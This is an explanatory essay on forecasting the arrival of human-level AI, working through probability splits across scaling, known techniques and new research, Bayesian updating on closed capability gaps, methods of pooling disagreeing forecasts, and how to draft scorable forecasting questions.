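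Suppose scaling has a 25 per cent chance of being enough. If it falls short, suppose known techniques have a 40 per cent chance of being enough. The probability for known techniques is then 40 per cent of the remaining 75 per cent, or 30 per cent. That leaves 45 per cent for the last two cases.

If turning a new research idea into a full-scale system takes two years, the idea has to arrive within seven years. The transformer is nine years old, so Lindy's Law gives a 7/(9 + 7) chance, or about 44 per cent, that an equally important idea will arrive in time. New research therefore gets 44 per cent of the remaining 45 per cent, or about 20 per cent, which leaves 25 per cent for "not by then". In the earlier notation, *s* is 25 per cent, *k* is 55 per cent and *a* is 75 per cent.

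This assumes that the next idea as big as the transformer will be the one human-level AI needs. If only half of such ideas would meet that need, the probability of the new-research route falls to about 10 per cent and that of "not by then" rises to 35 per cent. The 10 per cent is slightly too low, because a second idea might arrive within the seven years. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

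| Change | Scaling | Known techniques | New research | Not by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Only half of the ideas would be right | 25% | 30% | 10% | 35% |
| Engineering takes five years | 25% | 30% | 14% | 31% |
| In 2017, such an idea had a 1 in 20 chance of arriving each year | 25% | 30% | 9% | 36% |
| Known techniques have a 20% chance if scaling fails | 25% | 15% | 26% | 34% |
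| Scaling has a 10% chance | 10% | 36% | 24% | 30% |

In the last row, scaling loses 15 points but the total chance of human-level AI falls only from 75 to 70 per cent, because the other routes gain 10 points. That is realistic only if the reason for doubting scaling doesn't also count against the other routes.

The failure of scaling often lowers the chance that known techniques will be enough, because it is evidence that the problem is hard. Suppose human-level AI is equally likely to be close to present systems or far from them. Scaling has a 45 per cent chance of being enough if it is close and 5 per cent if it is far, for an average of 25 per cent. If scaling falls short, known techniques have a 60 per cent chance if human-level AI is close and 20 per cent if it is far, for an average of 40 per cent with the two cases still weighted equally. But once scaling has failed, the chance that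 human-level AI is close drops from 50 to 37 per cent, which lowers the chance for known techniques from 40 to 35 per cent. Applied to the 75 per cent left after scaling, this gives known techniques 26 per cent of the total rather than 30.

If known techniques fail as well, the chance that human-level AI is close drops to 22 per cent. Lindy's Law doesn't account for this drop, so 44 per cent is probably too high for new research. But systems below human level might still be good enough at AI research to speed it up.

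A forecaster should also check whether the total is believable. Davidson sometimes did this, adjusting his inputs when they implied an unreasonable chance of AGI by a given year. Here the total is 75 per cent by 2035. Researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in 2023 gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task by 2047, and those who answered in 2024 gave the same chance by 2042. The inputs are therefore too high unless the forecaster has a reason to think those researchers are too cautious, such as how badly experts underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

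### Updating when a gap closes

Suppose that by the end of 2028 a model with fixed weights does an office job for six months as well as a new employee, using only its notes and a longer context. Scaling would then have closed much of the continual-learning gap. To update, the forecaster estimates how likely this event was in each case, multiplies that likelihood by the case's earlier probability, and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. The likelihoods here are again invented.

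| Case | Before | Chance of the event in this case | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 25% | 60% | 15% | 50% |
| Known techniques | 30% | 30% | 9% | 30% |
| New research | 20% | 15% | 3% | 10% |
| Not by 2035 | 25% | 12% | 3% | 10% |
| Total | 100% | | 30% | 100% |

*s* alone can be updated with a shortcut. The event has a 60 per cent chance if scaling will be enough and a 20 per cent chance averaged over the other three cases, so the *likelihood ratio* is 3. Multiplying the original odds of 1 to 3 by this ratio gives 1 to 1, which makes *s* 50 per cent.

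If the event doesn't happen by the end of 2028, the same method lowers *s* to 14.3 per cent. As a check, the average of the two possible new values, weighted by their probabilities, should equal the starting value. The forecaster gave the event a probability of 30 per cent, so the average is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 14.3, or 25 per cent, as it should be. Someone who plans to raise *s* when a gap closes but not to lower it when the gap stays open would fail this check, because they can only become more confident.

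How the gap closes also matters. If a developer closes it with a published method of changing the model's weights, that is mainly evidence for known techniques. It is weak evidence about whether longer contexts would have worked, because the developer then has little reason to find out.

If five gaps close, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, multiplying the ratios gives 243, which would raise *s* from 25 per cent to almost 99. Multiplying is correct only if, within each case, one gap closing doesn't make the others more likely to close. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example where multiplying is right. Two experts start at 50 per cent, collect independent evidence and each end up at 25. Each has found evidence of 3 to 1 against the claim, so together they have 9 to 1 against, which gives a combined probability of 10 per cent.

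A commenter on that essay describes the opposite situation, in which two people each draw a large sample from the same urn and find that about a quarter of the balls are black. The second sample adds almost no information, because both people have measured the same thing.

Gaps in AI are often more like the urn. If a better way to train on checkable answers closes a gap in programming, it will probably close similar gaps in mathematics and data analysis too. After the first gap closes, the next might have a 90 per cent chance of closing if scaling will eventually be enough and 80 per cent if it won't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.125. If five gaps close, the first with a ratio of 3 and the other four with 1.125, *s* rises to 62 per cent instead of 99. For the same reason, the 32 famous mathematical problems solved in six months are not 32 separate reasons to believe in scaling. Closing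 a gap in a very different kind of work, such as running a business for a year, would be stronger evidence than another proof.

### Pooling forecasters who disagree

Combining two forecasts makes sense only if the forecasters were answering the same question. If one uses OpenAI's economic definition and the other requires AI to do every cognitive task, the average of their answers isn't a forecast for either definition.

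Suppose two forecasters agree on the question, but one gives scaling a 10 per cent chance and the other gives it 60. The simple average is 35 per cent. A common alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so here they are 1/9 and 3/2. The square root of their product is 0.41, which corresponds to a probability of 0.41/1.41, or 29 per cent.

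The gap between the two averages can be much larger when one forecast is extreme. Bouchard put the chance of AGI by 2032 below 0.1 per cent. Pooling 0.1 per cent with another forecaster's 50 per cent gives 25 per cent with the simple average and 3 per cent with the geometric mean of the odds. If Bouchard had said one in a million, the simple average would barely change, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.1 per cent.

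*Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends the simple average when one forecaster is roughly right and nobody knows which. The essay also points out that the geometric mean can produce probabilities that don't add up, which is a serious problem when there are four cases. For example:

| Case | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Simple average | Geometric mean of the odds | Same, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
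| Scaling | 10% | 60% | 35% | 29.0% | 32.4% |
| Known techniques | 30% | 20% | 25% | 24.7% | 27.6% |
| New research | 30% | 10% | 20% | 17.9% | 20.0% |
| Not by 2035 | 30% | 10% | 20% | 17.9% | 20.0% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89.5% | 100% |

Rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 100 per cent, but it also raises the pooled probability for scaling from 29 to 32 per cent, although neither forecaster has changed their mind about scaling. The figure rises only because they were also asked about the other cases.

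There are also good arguments for the geometric mean. An ideal reasoner would treat other people's forecasts as evidence and update on them. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) shows that geometric pooling can give the same result as this updating. When the forecasters start from the same beliefs, simple averaging can do this only in trivial cases.

Geometric pooling also has a slightly better record. On 847 resolved Metaculus questions, its average Brier score was 0.116, compared with 0.122 for the simple average. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Both averages were weighted towards recent forecasts. Without that weighting, the geometric mean's score worsened to 0.130, so using up-to-date forecasts mattered more than the choice of average. A forecast of human-level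 AI from early 2026 should therefore count for less if its author hasn't revisited it since the autumn's mathematical results.

For the four cases, the simple average is the better default because it keeps the total at 100 per cent. It should combine the final probabilities, not the answers to the separate steps. In the table, Forecaster A gives known techniques a 33 per cent chance if scaling fails, and Forecaster B gives them 50 per cent. Averaging these answers and multiplying by the average chance that scaling fails gives 27 per cent, while averaging the final probabilities gives 25 per cent. For a single yes-or-no question, the geometric mean is a reasonable choice.

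Both methods give an answer between the two forecasts, but the right answer sometimes lies outside that range. *Aggregating Forecasts*, a set of teaching slides, argues that three forecasts of 75 per cent usually justify a higher pooled forecast. If all three forecasters started at even odds and used independent evidence, the combined odds would be 27 to 1, or 96 per cent. But AI forecasters mostly study the same charts and read one another's posts, so their agreement justifies little or no extra confidence.

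Forecasters can also combine models. For his central estimate, Davidson gave 30 per cent weight each to models based on calendar time, research effort and compute, and 10 per cent to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusted the weights by how well each model had predicted that AGI would not arrive by 2020. Suppose two models start with equal weight, and one gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by now while the other gave it 10 per cent. Since AGI hasn't arrived, the first model's weight falls to 36 per cent and the second's rises to 64. The same adjustment slowly increases the weight on impossibility, because if AGI is impossible, it was certain not to arrive.

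Pooling can hide how much people disagree. A reader who sees only "35 per cent" can't tell whether both forecasters said 35 or one said 10 and the other 60. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of these methods, also covers imprecise probabilities, which represent an opinion with more than one number. Someone pooling forecasts of 10 and 60 per cent could report that range alongside the average.

### Why the numbers stay fragile

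Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, about 30 per cent of the events to which they give a 30 per cent chance happen. Checking this takes many resolved forecasts, and there are none for human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of AI timelines in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had failed. If human-level AI arrived in 2033, that would still be only one result. A forecaster who had given it a 75 per cent chance would score better than one who had given it 40 per cent, but could have been lucky.

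Results on shorter-term questions help only a little in deciding whose forecasts to trust. Between 2021 and 2023, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of AI benchmark scores with the actual results. Both AI experts and superforecasters had expected slower progress. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low. This is a reason to prefer the researchers' forecasts on benchmarks, but it doesn't show who is better at judging whether a new idea is necessary. Sarma and colleagues also mention a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters and specialists still disagreed widely about AI risks after months of discussion. Nobody can yet say which group was right.

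The split between known techniques and new research also depends on a judgement about whether a published description was detailed enough for a competent team to build from. Suppose another forecaster thinks that in a third of the futures the first assigns to known techniques, the decisive method was too vague in December 2026 to count as known. In the worked example, known techniques would fall from 30 to 20 per cent and new research would rise from 20 to 30, even though both forecasters expect the same technology on the same dates. The total chance of human-level AI doesn't depend on this judgement, so *a* is less fragile than the split between the routes.

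Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation about the growth in components per chip became a target for the industry, and he called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Confidence in scaling attracts money for larger training runs, which makes scaling more likely to succeed. It could also delay the alternatives. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander expects laboratories to avoid new paradigms as long as language models keep improving. If they don't seriously look for one until 2030, they will have about four years to find it instead of seven. The chance of finding it in time then drops from 44 to 31 per cent, and the probability of the new-research case drops from 20 to 14 per cent.

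Finally, we may never learn which case was true, because the first human-level system will probably mix all three routes. Researchers could remove one new method at a time and retrain the system, but at full scale each test might cost as much as training the original. So forecasters can eventually score their estimates of *a*, but *s* and *k* may remain matters of opinion even after human-level AI exists.

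### Whether to state numbers at all

Given these problems, Sarma and colleagues advise policymakers to treat forecasts as tools for organising scenarios, "not point estimates to optimize around". They rate the robustness of compute trends, investment and the general shift towards earlier forecasts as "high", the continuation of scaling laws as "medium" and specific dates as "low". They compare AGI to a crisis over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is.

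Sarma and colleagues also argue that a probability alone is little help in making a decision. An official who hears that an event has a 20 per cent chance still doesn't know whether a given policy would change that chance. Forecasts would be more useful if they showed how the outlook changes under different policies. They therefore recommend choosing in advance what evidence would lead planners to reconsider. One of their examples is AI that can complete several-week software projects without help. But they warn against tying automatic responses to such events, because people rarely agree at the time on what a milestone means.

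This is good advice for a government that has to prepare for several futures anyway. But planners who decline to state probabilities still have to decide how much to spend on each scenario, and that decision implies a view of how likely each one is. Stating their probabilities lets other people check that view.

Putting numbers on the cases also helps identify which disagreements matter. Suppose a funder can spend $10 million on alternatives to language models, and the work would be worth $80 million in the new-research case and nothing otherwise. The grant is worthwhile on average if that case has more than a 12.5 per cent chance, so the funder should pay if the chance is 20 per cent but not if it is 10. In the worked example, the estimate was 20 per cent if all major new ideas would be the right ones and 10 per cent if only half would be, so the funder knows to investigate that assumption.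 If the work would be worth $500 million, the threshold would be 2 per cent and the funder could ignore the disagreement.

Verbal estimates can hide disagreement, since two people may both say that scaling "might well be enough" when one means 20 per cent and the other means 70. The best compromise between vague words and false precision is to publish the inputs, a range for each and the resulting probabilities rounded to the nearest 5 points. An estimate such as "25 per cent for scaling, plausibly 10 to 50" is specific enough for readers to dispute, but it does not imply that anyone can distinguish 25 per cent from 27.

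### Questions that could be scored

Some existing forecasting questions come close to the boundaries between the scenarios. The researchers Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle have a bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still lead on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money prediction market, put the chance at 64 per cent. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) asks almost the same question about the same date, and its 19 forecasters put the chance at 98 per cent. The figures may come from different dates, but a gap this large on such a short-term question is a reason not to rely on a single small market.

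Even a clear "yes" would be little evidence about scaling, because reasoning models are transformers too, and developers had to add new training methods to get them. Two longer-term questions have the same limitation. Barnett's *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* had a median answer of 95 per cent on Metaculus in 2024, and Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* stood at 44 per cent. Together, they imply about a 50 per cent chance that the first AGI will use deep learning with some other architecture, which could be a known technique or a new idea.

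The second of these questions is still a good model for drafting. It counts a hybrid as a transformer only if attention does more than half of the work of combining information from different parts of the input. If the developer doesn't publish enough detail to tell, the question is resolved using the developer's own description of the system. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* similarly lists the changes to a transformer that would still count as the same architecture. A freeze date needs a list like this, written before anyone knows the answer. By contrast, another Manifold market depends on whether breakthroughs beyond transformers were "essential" to reaching AGI, so its traders are betting partly on whether experts will say AGI could have been built without them.

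Better questions ask about results that somebody can observe within a few years. Here are three, each with a deadline of 31 December 2028:

- Will an independent group publish a test in which an AI system with fixed weights does an office job for six months, and graders who don't know who did the work rate it at least as highly as the work of the median new employee? The system may keep notes. If nobody runs such a test, the question is void.
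- Will an independent group show that a model with at least 100 billion weights can learn ten skills in turn, using a method published before 1 December 2026, and still have at least 90 per cent of its best score on each skill at the end? Again, the question is void if nobody runs the test.
- Will two independent groups find that a training method first published after 1 December 2026 matches the best published recipe of that date with a tenth of the compute? The older recipe must use at least 10²⁴ operations in the comparison. If no such finding appears, the answer is "no", since other groups would almost certainly test a method that promised so much.

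A "yes" to the office-job question would mainly raise *s*. The question about ten skills is relevant to *k*, but its threshold is hard to meet. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the model trained with SDPO kept only about 60 per cent of its early maths score after learning three more subjects. The question about new training methods measures how often researchers find big ideas, so it is relevant to the gap between *k* and *a*, although a more efficient method won't necessarily give models a capability they lack.

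The Brier score can then compare forecasters. Someone who gives the office-job test a 30 per cent chance scores 0.49 if the system passes, while someone who says 60 per cent scores 0.16. Three questions are far too few to establish calibration, so forecasters would need dozens, covering many kinds of work. Before each deadline, they should also write down how likely a "yes" is in each of the four cases. Otherwise they can decide afterwards that they expected the result, and leave their probabilities unchanged.
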